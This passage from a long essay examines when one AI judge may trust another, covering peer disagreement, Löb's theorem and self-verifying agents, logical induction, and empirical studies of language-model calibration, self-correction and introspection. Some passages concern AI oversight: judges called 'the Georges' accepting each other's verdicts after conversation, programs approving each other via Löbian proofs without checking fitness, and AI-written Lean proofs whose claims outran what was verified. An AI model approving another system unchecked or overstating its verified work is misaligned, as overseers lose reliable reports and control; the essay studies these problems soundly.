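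Linda Zagzebski, another American philosopher, argued in 2012 for the stronger conclusion that consistent self-trust can require someone to treat another person as an authority on what to believe. Worsnip explains that Zagzebski applies Raz's idea of pre-emption to belief, so that the authority's opinion replaces a person's own reasons. The usual argument for this is that non-experts tend to make an expert's view worse when they combine it with their own assessment. Worsnip also reports Jennifer Lackey's objection that an expert may say something obviously absurd. People have to keep using some of their own judgement to notice that.

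The step from self-trust to trust in others depends on similarity, so it should be strongest for a copy. A person can always cite some difference between her mind and her neighbour's, but an AI judge that trusts its own reasoning and refuses to trust the same model running on another machine has almost no difference to cite. If Foley and Zagzebski are right that people who trust themselves have reason to trust others, the judge has even more reason to trust its copy.

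But that is a reason to extend trust, and the copy's agreement still adds very little evidence. Alvin Goldman, whose work Worsnip discusses, argues that if one expert uncritically reflects another's opinion, the second opinion adds no weight. Lackey replies that human experts are rarely that dependent, because they do at least some checking of each other's work. A copy can check too, but it will tend to miss the mistakes that the judge would have missed.

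A copy of the judge is more useful when it has read something the judge hasn't, because the judge can trust the copy's summary about as much as its own. Because the two are alike, evidence against one also counts against the other. If the copy fails a set of questions with known answers, the judge has good reason to expect that it would have failed many of them too.

### When a peer disagrees

In 2007, the philosopher Adam Elga asked how someone should respond when an equally good judge disagrees with them. In one of his examples, two friends who consider each other equally good at judging races watch a horse race. Afterward, one is confident that Horse A won, and the other is equally confident that Horse B won. Elga argues that neither can use their own verdict on the race as evidence that the other is wrong. Each should rely on what they would have said before thinking about this race,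 which is that if they disagreed, either of them was equally likely to be mistaken. They should therefore consider the two horses about equally likely to have won.

Elga supports this with a version of bootstrapping. If one friend always favoured her own view, after twenty disagreements she could credit herself with twenty correct calls and her friend with none. She could then conclude that she was the better judge, even though she had scored both records by her own judgement.

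An ordering agent that disagrees with a forecasting agent about tomorrow's antibiotic use should follow the same rule. It may trust the forecaster less for overlooking this morning's admissions or for having a poor record, since it could have known both without doing its own forecast. It may not trust the forecaster less just for reaching a different figure. If the two agents are copies of the same model, their disagreement is more informative than agreement would have been. When they give incompatible answers to the same question from the same information, at least one of them has made a mistake, and the model is less dependable on this kind of question than either copy might have assumed.

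The rule helps less when a disagreement extends to many connected questions. Elga discusses two people at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion and almost everything connected with it. Once they set aside those disputed questions, they have too little left in common to judge which of them is more likely to be right. He concludes that they needn't treat each other as peers on the question of abortion. That may be reasonable for the two people, but the Georges could use the same reasoning to dismiss any human who disagreed with them about what makes a mind fit to give orders.

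### Five kinds of evidence for a novice

Goldman took up Socrates' problem in 2001. He asked how a novice who can't judge the subject matter could choose between two experts who disagree, and he listed five kinds of evidence. The table shows whether each kind comes from outside the judge's own reasoning.

| Evidence | From outside the judge's own reasoning? |
|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other | No. The judge decides which of them argues better. |
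| Agreement from other experts | Partly. They must have reached their views separately from the expert and from the judge. |
| Third parties' appraisals of the experts, including credentials | Yes, but the judge then needs a reason to trust the third parties. |
| The experts' interests and biases | Mostly. Records may show who pays an expert, but the judge can miss a bias that it shares. |
| The experts' past records | Yes, wherever somebody can check the outcomes. |

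A judge that relies on the experts' arguments is likely to favour a candidate that reasons like the judge, because that candidate's arguments will use steps the judge already accepts. A copy of the judge would probably do very well by this standard. Counting how many experts agree is better, provided that the judge doesn't count a hundred copies of one model as a hundred experts. An AI system's credentials might be a test score or a developer's approval, and somebody must have designed the test or earned the right to approve.

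Goldman thought that an expert's past record might be the best evidence a novice can get. Worsnip's objection seems to apply here, since a person who can check an expert's record has less need of the expert. Goldman answers that a novice may be unable to judge a claim at one time but able to check it easily at another. Few people can work out when an eclipse will be visible from a particular town, but anyone there can see whether it is visible on the day. Patients can check some of a doctor's predictions in the same way, and Socrates left out this evidence.

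Some questions are never settled by an event that everyone can observe, such as an eclipse. Worsnip reports that the philosopher Michael Huemer advises ordinary people to suspend judgement when experts disagree and nobody can tell which is right. The ordering agent can suspend judgement about the forecast, but it still has to do something about tomorrow's delivery. It may do best to leave the existing order in place and ask someone at the hospital.

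### What the circle leaves open

Neither humans nor AI judges can prove that their reasoning is reliable without already relying on it. A reasoner that never contradicts itself also faces formal limits on what it can prove about itself.

Unreliability is easier to discover. If a judge decides that the hospital needs a delivery, then looks at the same figures in a different order and decides that it doesn't, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, and nobody has to trust the judge to see that. If the judge concludes that it has made a mistake, then it has made one, because the conclusion is either right or itself a mistake. But concluding that it has made no mistakes doesn't prove that it hasn't, since a badly flawed judge could reach the same conclusion.

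However, finding a fault doesn't restore trust. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone with reason to doubt her colour vision can't regain confidence in it by looking at more colours. She needs a source that isn't in doubt, such as a friend with good eyesight or an instrument that measures wavelengths.

A judge can also learn from outcomes. The ordering agent can record the forecaster's estimate and its own each evening, then compare both with what the wards used the next day. It still relies on its ability to read the count and subtract, but those abilities are separate from forecasting, so it can use them to test the forecasts. The test works best if somebody fixes the scoring rule beforehand, so that the agent can't explain away a bad result. A hospital manager can do the scoring without trusting either agent.

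## What a reasoner can prove about itself or an equal

Two theorems of mathematical logic, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931 and Martin Löb in 1955, show that a machine that acts only on mathematical proofs can't certify its own reliability, or that of an equal, unless its reasoning is inconsistent. Such a machine seems like the best candidate for doing so, because a correct proof from true axioms never has a false conclusion. It therefore doesn't have to wait for outcomes, whereas the hospital has to wait a day to find out whether a forecast was right.

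### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules, precise enough for a computer to check any proof line by line. Both theorems concern systems that can do arithmetic with whole numbers, and the standard example is Peano arithmetic. A proof is a string of symbols, so it can be encoded as a number. Claims about proofs then become claims about numbers, which lets the system reason about its own proofs.

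Call the system S, and write Prov(A) for the sentence "S has a proof of A". S is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The sentence Con(S), "S is consistent", is therefore short for "not Prov(0 = 1)". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is:

If S is consistent, then S does not prove Con(S).

An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one stating that it is consistent, because anything follows from a contradiction. If a system covered by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent.

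Löb's theorem covers every sentence, not just contradictions. Ideally S would prove Prov(A) → A for each sentence A, meaning "if S has a proof of A, then A". Together these sentences express the soundness of S. Löb showed:

If S proves Prov(A) → A, then S proves A.

So S can prove "if S proves A, then A is true" only when it can already prove A. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where A is 0 = 1.

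The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that S can prove equivalent to Prov(L) → A. In words, L is roughly "if this sentence is provable, then A". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists this kind of self-reference as one condition for the theorem, along with three facts about provability:

- If S proves a sentence, it can also prove that it does.
- S can prove that whenever it proves both B and B → C, it proves C.
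- S can prove that whenever it proves B, it proves Prov(B).

The argument then runs:

1. Suppose S proves Prov(A) → A.
2. S can show that if it proves L, it also proves Prov(L) → A, because the two are equivalent.
3. S can show that if it proves L, it also proves Prov(L). Together with step 2, this gives Prov(L) → Prov(A).
4. Combining this with the supposition in step 1 gives Prov(L) → A.
5. That sentence is equivalent to L, so S has now proved L.
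6. Having proved L, S can prove Prov(L), and step 4 then gives A.

The argument doesn't depend on which machine runs S, so it applies to a machine's equals as well as to the machine itself. A consistent formal reasoner can't prove that everything it or an equal proves is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

### A machine and its assistant

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, works out what this means in practice, mostly with cases adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. A machine reasons in S and may take some action once it has verified a sentence A. For example, it may open a valve once it has proved that the pressure will stay within limits.

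The machine builds an assistant to search for proofs in the same system S and send an alert when it finds a proof of A. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in S, so when the alert comes, it can conclude that A has a proof in S, written Prov(A). But it needs to prove A itself before it can open the valve, and by Löb's theorem it can't prove that Prov(A) implies A unless it can already prove A. So it has to fetch the assistant's proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof is valid.

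The machine has the same difficulty with its own future work. Suppose it finds a short argument that a certain method would produce a proof of A, but the proof would be too long for any computer to write out. The machine still can't act, even though it has shown that a proof exists.

The Georges had much less evidence than Weaver's machine. Each accepted the other's verdict after some conversation, whereas the machine knows for certain that its assistant reasons correctly by the same rules, and even that knowledge isn't enough.

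### Accepting "provable" as permission

Both difficulties have an obvious fix. If a proof of A permits an action, an engineer can program the machine to let a proof of Prov(A) permit it too. The machine can then act on the alert and open the valve without deriving A. It hasn't overcome the obstacle by reasoning, because the engineer has supplied the missing trust.

Weaver describes two further cases that this repair can't handle. In one, the condition for acting is a general statement, such as "the pressure is safe at every minute". The machine might prove that, for each minute n, S can prove the pressure is safe at minute n, yet be unable to prove the general statement itself. The repair would let the machine act on a proof that S can prove the general statement, but the machine has only the weaker result that S can prove each instance.

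S supplies an example of this gap. Let A(n) be "n is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1". S can show that every A(n) has a proof by considering two possibilities:

- If n isn't the code number of such a proof, a finite calculation confirms this, and S can carry it out.
- If n is the code number of such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n).

But "A(n) for every n" amounts to Con(S), which S can't prove if S is consistent. Extra computing time wouldn't help, because no such proof exists.

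In Weaver's other case, the machine proves "A or Prov(A)" without proving either part. It ought to be able to act, since A is either true or provable. But the repaired rule requires it to prove A or Prov(A) separately. Adding Prov(Prov(A)) and so on to the list of permitted grounds doesn't help.

A cruder repair would delete every mention of provability before checking whether a sentence permits the action. Weaver shows that this can turn a true sentence into a false one. Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1". Deleting the mentions of provability leaves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if Peano arithmetic is consistent.

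James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) takes a related approach, in which a program proves that proofs of safety will exist later. This is still a claim about proofs, so someone has to justify the step from "provably safe" to "safe".

### Trusting only weaker systems

A machine can prove that another system is sound if its own system is stronger. Let S1 be S plus every sentence of the form Prov(A) → A, where Prov refers to proofs in S. A machine that reasons in S1 can act on any alert from an assistant that reasons in S. It also handles both cases where the repair failed, because S1 can derive "A(n) for every n" from "S has a proof of each A(n)".

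However, the machine can't prove that another S1 machine is sound. For that it would need S2, which adds the soundness of S1, and so on. This is a problem when an agent builds a successor, which builds another in turn. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes this succession as an agent tiling itself, since the design repeats like tiles on a floor. If each agent may build only successors that it can prove sound, an S5 agent can build an S4 agent, which can build an S3 agent. The fifth successor reasons in plain S, with no added layers left.

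The successors can have faster hardware and more memory than their predecessors, but each accepts fewer proofs than the one before. This is a serious restriction, because people mostly want a successor to improve on the present system. The argument for S also does little to persuade an outsider who doubts S, because it comes from a system that assumes everything in S and more.

### Replacing truth with assertibility

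Weaver's own proposal keeps the machine and its assistant at the same strength but changes what they prove about each other. He adds to S a new predicate, Assert, where Assert(A) means that A is assertible, or that a perfect rational justification for A exists. The new system can always infer Assert(A) from A, but it has no general rule for inferring A from Assert(A).

Every axiom of the new system is assertible, and each step of a proof leads from assertible sentences to another assertible sentence. The system can carry out this argument about itself, so it proves that everything it proves is assertible. Prov now refers to proofs in the new system, and the two difficult cases come out as follows:

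- If every A(n) has a proof, every A(n) is assertible. One of Weaver's axioms then makes the general statement assertible.
- If "A or Prov(A)" holds, A is assertible either way.

An engineer can therefore permit the machine to act whenever it proves that A is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the system never proves that assertible sentences are true. Adding a rule that infers A from "A is assertible" would make the system inconsistent, as a sentence L equivalent to "L is not assertible" shows. If L held, it would be assertible, which contradicts L, so the system proves that L is false. This means that L is assertible, and the added rule would then let the system prove L as well.

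Weaver proves that if the axioms of S are true, the new system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible. This protects the machine's owner if the owner already accepts S. The machine can't infer by itself that an assertible sentence is true, so somebody else has to decide that assertibility is good enough. When it reasons about assertibility, the machine must also give up the usual law that a sentence is either true or false, since that law would bring the contradiction back.

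### Changing the logic of knowledge

The obstacle also affects standard models of knowledge and belief. In the logic that researchers most often use for knowledge, everything an agent knows is true, and the agent knows that it knows it. Ahrenbach points out that Löb's theorem follows once the agent can consider sentences about its own knowledge. The rule that knowledge is true then leads to the absurd result that the agent knows every sentence. In the most common logic of belief, the rule that an agent never believes a contradiction similarly leads to a proof that it does believe one.

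Forbidding self-reference would prevent this, but Ahrenbach objects that people can think about self-referential sentences and that any advanced artificial agent will be able to as well. He therefore proposes two logics with relaxed axioms. He says that dropping the rule that whatever is known is true would go against the history of Western philosophy, and he leaves that option for future work.

Another option is to drop the rule that if an agent knows something, it also knows that it knows it. Step 3 of Löb's proof then fails. The agent can now know something without knowing that it does, which is plausible for people. This doesn't help Weaver's machine, though, because provability in S satisfies the rule regardless of what the designer prefers. Dropping the rule also leaves some paradoxes in place, such as the one created by the sentence "I do not know this sentence". If the agent knew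 the sentence, it would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know it, which makes it true. But an agent that knows whatever it can prove can follow this argument, and so it does know the sentence. A workable logic needs some further limit, either on self-reference or on what the agent automatically knows.

Ahrenbach also mentions research in which Löb's theorem helps agents to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. This fact is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both programs cooperate.

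The same reasoning would apply to two judges if each approves the other when it finds a proof that the other approves it. They would approve each other without either having checked the other's fitness.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

A reasoner that deals in probabilities doesn't need to prove that its conclusions are true before relying on them. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed a way for such a reasoner to have accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. Write P(A) for its probability for A. For any numbers a and b, their condition is:

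If a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P(A) < b) = 1

In words, if the reasoner's probability for A lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that it lies in that range. The strict inequalities avoid a contradiction. Take a sentence G equivalent to "my probability for G is below 1". If that probability were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of this and therefore certain of G, so the probability would be 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 1, which means the reasoner is certain of G even though G is false. But it is also certain that the probability is above 0.999, or any other number below 1, so its error about its own probability is smaller than any positive margin.

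Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe the framework in *Understanding Trust* as a way to handle self-reference without contradiction, but they point out that no feasible computation can carry it out.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, has an algorithm that a computer can run, though extremely slowly. It treats mathematical sentences like shares in a market. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and its price is the reasoner's current probability for the sentence. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. For example, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is 7" settles at about 0.1 for large n. If the price stayed at 0.2, a trader could keep selling such shares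 and profit without limit.

The same reasoning applies to the inductor's own future prices. If today's prices were predictably out of line with later ones, a trader could buy or sell now and reverse the trade later. Garrabrant and colleagues used this idea to show that a logical inductor comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Roughly, for a sentence A and a threshold t:

P_now(A | P_later(A) ≥ t) ≥ t

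This closely resembles the condition for total trust in Dorst and colleagues' work, with the current inductor as the judge and its later self as the expert. The relation holds only approximately, but the error shrinks towards zero as the inductor keeps running. Nobody can say in general when the error will be small, and Demski and colleagues warn that the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

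A copy that has run for longer on the same inputs is in effect the inductor's later self, so the result covers it. If the copy has run for exactly as long, it has the same prices, so the inductor can't learn anything from it. The result doesn't cover an inductor that somebody else built.

### From self-trust to trust in another inductor

Demski and colleagues study tiling for agents that choose actions by expected value instead of by proof. They count an agent as trusting another if it would not want to modify the other agent when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent's earlier stages trust its later stages to keep them. They want results that respect what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle. Under this principle, the trusting agent may not be able to predict what the trusted agent will do, so it has to rely on general facts about how that agent decides.

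Their agents use updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. If only its outward behaviour affects the outcome, it never has a reason to rewrite itself, because the original plan could have included anything a rewritten agent would do. But this result has little bearing on trust, because it involves only one agent making one decision.

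The other version chooses each response separately, and it can have good reason to distrust itself. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that presses a red or green button, forgets its choice and then chooses again. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. An agent that is more than two-thirds sure that its other choice will be red should press red, so two runs of the same sound procedure can both choose red and earn $5 instead of $10.

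Demski and colleagues prove that this second kind of agent doesn't prefer to modify itself if several assumptions hold. One is that each modification changes only one response. Another, which they regard as rather strong, is that the agent never underestimates how well its best future action will turn out, even before it knows which action that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call the results sketches. *Understanding Trust project update*, which Demski published in January 2026, describes a follow-up paper in which every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning, and calls that paper an incremental improvement.

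Even a realistic theorem of this kind would show only that an agent approves of itself. The agent judges a modification by its own beliefs and goals, so bad goals could persist as well as good ones.

Demski's more recent work is closer to the question of one system judging another. His project description for MATS, a research training programme, proposes a model with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing progress in AI. The question is when the first should trust the second. In a later post, *What comes with cheap math*, Demski describes adapting Dorst and colleagues' account of total trust to logical inductors with Anson Berns. This gives them a general criterion of trustworthiness, which they apply to particular proposals. Demski concentrates on positive results and Berns on negative ones.

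The project had produced many candidate results by then, but they weren't yet established theorems. AI systems generated most of the mathematics and wrote proofs for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Demski hadn't read those proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems, and he had already found several large gaps between what the AI claimed and what Lean had verified. Lean checks proofs line by line, as Weaver's machine had to, and is just as reliable here. But this check can't show that a theorem's formal statement matches its English description, or that the model resembles the world. Demski also lists simplifications in the model, such as ignoring self-fulfilling predictions.

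### Rice's theorem

A judge could also examine a candidate's program instead of its reasoning, to check whether the program will ever do something unacceptable. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program. His theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property depends only on what a program does and not on how its code is written.

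No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever cancel a delivery. For any program Q that can't cancel deliveries, we can write a new program that runs Q and then cancels a delivery if Q finishes. If such a checker existed, we could use it on the new program to find out whether Q ever finishes. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a particular program. If the code contains no command for cancelling deliveries and no way to call another program that does, a short inspection is enough to show that it won't cancel any. A checker can also answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", and a cautious judge can reject every program that gets a "don't know", though this will turn away some that would have behaved well. Developers can reduce the number of these mistaken rejections by writing programs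 that are easy to check.

### How far the theorems apply to language models

Gödel's and Löb's theorems are about consistent systems with fixed axioms, and Weaver's cases add a machine that acts only on proofs. A language model has no fixed list of axioms, sometimes contradicts itself and acts on whatever text it produces, with or without a proof. A model's claim that its reasoning is reliable may be true or false, but it doesn't violate Löb's theorem, and it isn't a sign of inconsistency as it would be in S.

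The theorems matter more when developers build software that lets a language model act only on formally verified conclusions. The Löbian obstacle causes no problem if the software checks each proof. It arises if the software has to prove, within its own system, that it may skip the check whenever an equally strong system reports success, or that an equally strong replacement for its checker will accept only truths. People can still approve the replacement on other grounds, much as mathematicians rely on Peano arithmetic without requiring a proof of its consistency from within it.

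Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a model that reads a limited amount of text and writes a limited amount in reply, because someone could in principle try every input. But if the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^470 possible inputs of just 100 fragments, so no one could try them all in practice. An agent that can store unlimited notes and run its own programs is closer to the kind of system the theorem covers.

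None of these theorems limits what anyone can learn from a sample. Suppose the owner of Weaver's machine picks 300 of the assistant's past alerts at random, checks the proofs independently and finds no errors. If 1% or more of the alerts had been wrong, the chance of finding none would have been at most about 5%. The owner can reasonably let the machine act on similar alerts when an occasional mistake would do little harm. The sample doesn't prove that the next alert is right, and it gives little protection if the assistant later faces much harder problems. A sample of a language model's answers supports trust in the same way, as long as whoever checks them doesn't make the same mistakes as the model.

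## How well language models know their own reliability

A model's owner can measure how often it is right by checking a sample of its answers. But a model choosing between its own view and an instructor's may have to decide before anyone has checked any answers. It can estimate how likely it is to be right, reread its reasoning for mistakes, or report what is going on inside it. Researchers test these abilities separately because a model may have one without the others. For example, a model may correctly estimate that it gets about a third of similar tasks wrong, yet be unable to find the mistake in a particular answer.

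### Confidence and accuracy

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and 70 are correct. Its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. If its stated confidence had been 70% for each answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated.

Models are more confident in some answers than in others. Researchers therefore sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap for each group and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

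ECE = sum over all groups of (group's share of the answers) × |group's accuracy − group's average confidence|

If the same model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, its ECE over all 200 answers is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

Overconfidence can cancel the benefit of real knowledge in a model's score. The 100 answers at 90% confidence have an average squared error of 0.25, where lower is better. The model would have scored the same by saying 50% every time, as if it knew nothing. If it had said 70%, its actual accuracy, it would have scored 0.21.

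A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model gets 70 of 100 answers right and gives 70% confidence for every one, it is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 30 mistakes. Researchers measure the ability to tell them apart with a score called AUROC. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses a version of it for agents' estimates of whether a task is feasible. In that version, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen feasible task got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen infeasible one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

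### Predicting success on long tasks

The best-known early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, showed that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. But an agent's success depends on a long series of steps, so a model that can predict whether it will name a capital city correctly may not be able to predict whether it can repair a program.

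Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended the test to 100 software repairs, most of which required changes to several files. One copy of a model attempted each repair, while other copies estimated its chance of success. Some of these saw only the task and the existing code, others saw part of the attempt, and others saw the finished change, called a patch. None of the estimating copies could run the tests that would show whether the repair worked.

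| Model | Repairs that succeeded | Predicted a quarter of the way through | Predicted three quarters of the way through | Predicted from the finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the attempt by about the same amount whether the repair was going to succeed or fail, so the drop is little evidence that a model could tell when it was in trouble. For all three models, when a copy saw the finished patch, its confidence was well above the true success rate.

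Copies that had seen only the task and the code ranked the tasks by likelihood of success slightly better than copies that had also seen the patch. The AUROC was 0.62 without the patch and 0.58 with it for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. One task, adding a dark-mode option to a web browser, suggests how a patch can mislead. Before the attempt, a copy estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting without looking it up. A copy that saw the patch judged its logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

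Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, this only lowered every estimate by a similar amount. Kaddour and colleagues reduced GPT's ECE much further, to 0.01, by rescaling its original estimates to fit the known results. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on patches that failed than on patches that worked. This suggests that looking for bugs helped them tell the two apart, though neither model's result was statistically significant. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, doesn't explain the overconfidence, because the models were also overconfident about each other's patches.

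Agreement between the three models was not a reliable sign that they were right either. When they predicted before the attempt, all three gave the same verdict on 87% of the tasks but were right in only 13% of those cases.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models a similar set of repairs and asked them to estimate their chance of success again after every action. All the models were overconfident. Claude's Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, predicted their success no better than the others, and sometimes worse, although the researchers had expected them to do better.

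In another of their experiments, a model received nine offers of programming work in turn, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. After each job it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers by the fifth one, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices made sense given their estimates of their own chances of success, so the losses came from estimates that were too high.

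More recent models are still overconfident, to varying degrees. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks from the descriptions alone. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their estimates on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell. Barkan and colleagues found no general improvement in newer and larger models, though successive Claude models did improve on single-step tasks. A developer would therefore need to measure calibration again for each model, and preferably for each kind of task.

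### Finding one's own mistakes

A judge that can't estimate its reliability may not be able to improve it by checking its own work. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying to do so could make their answers worse. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which summarises this research, also reports a later finding that self-correction sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones.

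A model that reviews its own answers can end up with fewer right, even if it fixes real mistakes. Suppose 80 of its 100 answers are right. If it fixes 5 of the 20 wrong answers but spoils 6 of the 80 right ones, it ends up with 79 right. A more reliable model has more right answers that it could spoil, so it gains from a review only if it very rarely marks right answers as wrong.

When a model fails to correct a mistake, it may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by putting the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In one of the simplest cases, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when the user wrote it, but when the claim was in its own reply, the model ended the reply there without correcting it.

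Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's reply) ÷ (accuracy with the mistake in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when a mistake seems to be its own rather than the user's. For example, a model whose success rate falls from 80% to 20% has a blind spot of 75%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

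The cause seems to be the examples that developers use to train models to answer questions. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "but" and "however". The typical example contained none in ordinary training sets, but 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. Further training on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced one model's blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training, which shows that the models already had much of the knowledge they needed.

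Models trained to reason at length had only a small blind spot, and some did slightly better with their own apparent mistakes than with the user's. DeepSeek-V3, which lacks this training, recovered from 57% of the mistakes in its own reply. With "Wait" added, it recovered from 90%, about the same as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning still had a blind spot of 49% on the easiest questions, compared with 83% for an ordinary model of the same size.

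So the 2023 finding no longer describes all models. But Tsui inserted mistakes that the models had not necessarily made themselves, and models have more trouble catching their own. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. George Ten was therefore right that a fresh reader can help, but a copy in Nine's position would probably have missed about 90% of the mistakes that Ten had missed. Some of those mistakes may come from missing knowledge, which a model can't gain by rereading its answer or being prompted with the word "Wait".

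### Reporting internal states

A judge might claim to know more about its own answer than anyone else can, including whether it remembered a fact clearly or was only guessing. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, but other people have to go by what you say and do.

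An outsider might be able to work out what a model correctly reports about itself, so a correct self-report doesn't prove that the model has privileged access. The key control is to give another model the same evidence and see whether it does as well. Felix Binder and colleagues used this control in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained a model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations, then trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. Every model they tested predicted its own behaviour better than the other models trained to predict it, which suggests that it used information the records didn't contain.

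A judge benefits most from knowing whether its answer is correct. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly. The classifiers used the model's activations, which are large sets of numbers it computes as it reads the question. As a control, the researchers tried to make the same prediction from the activations of a different model that had read the same question.

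The model's own activations gave no consistent advantage, partly because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A sign that one would fail was therefore also a sign that the other would. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, perhaps because they show whether it has retrieved the fact. There was still no advantage in mathematics. The factual result shows only that the information exists inside the model, since a classifier read it and the model didn't report it.

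Models have also failed the control on a much simpler question about themselves, whether their temperature, the setting that determines how random their choice of words is, was high or low. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a sentence and then answer that question. Whatever the setting, the models nearly always said "high" after a sentence meant to be crazy and "low" after a factual one. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and none beat guessing. Song and colleagues compare relying on one's own output to learning that one has a fever from a thermometer, which anyone else could read too.

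Some newer evidence suggests otherwise. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps an observer predict what the model will do next. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Part of this advantage may come from reasoning the model wrote out before answering, but models that wrote out no reasoning had an advantage too.

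### Detecting an injected thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested self-reports by changing a model's internal state and asking whether it noticed. The experiments used Claude models made by Anthropic, where Lindsey works, and ran as follows:

1. Record the model's activations when it reads a request to talk about a word such as "dust".
2. Subtract its average activations for other words, which leaves a pattern that represents "dust".
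3. Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into it, then add the pattern to its activations while asking whether it detects one.

A trial counted as a success only if the model named the injected thought correctly and had reported noticing it before mentioning the word. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. In a typical failure, the injected word was "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything but then remarked that the ocean remained calm.

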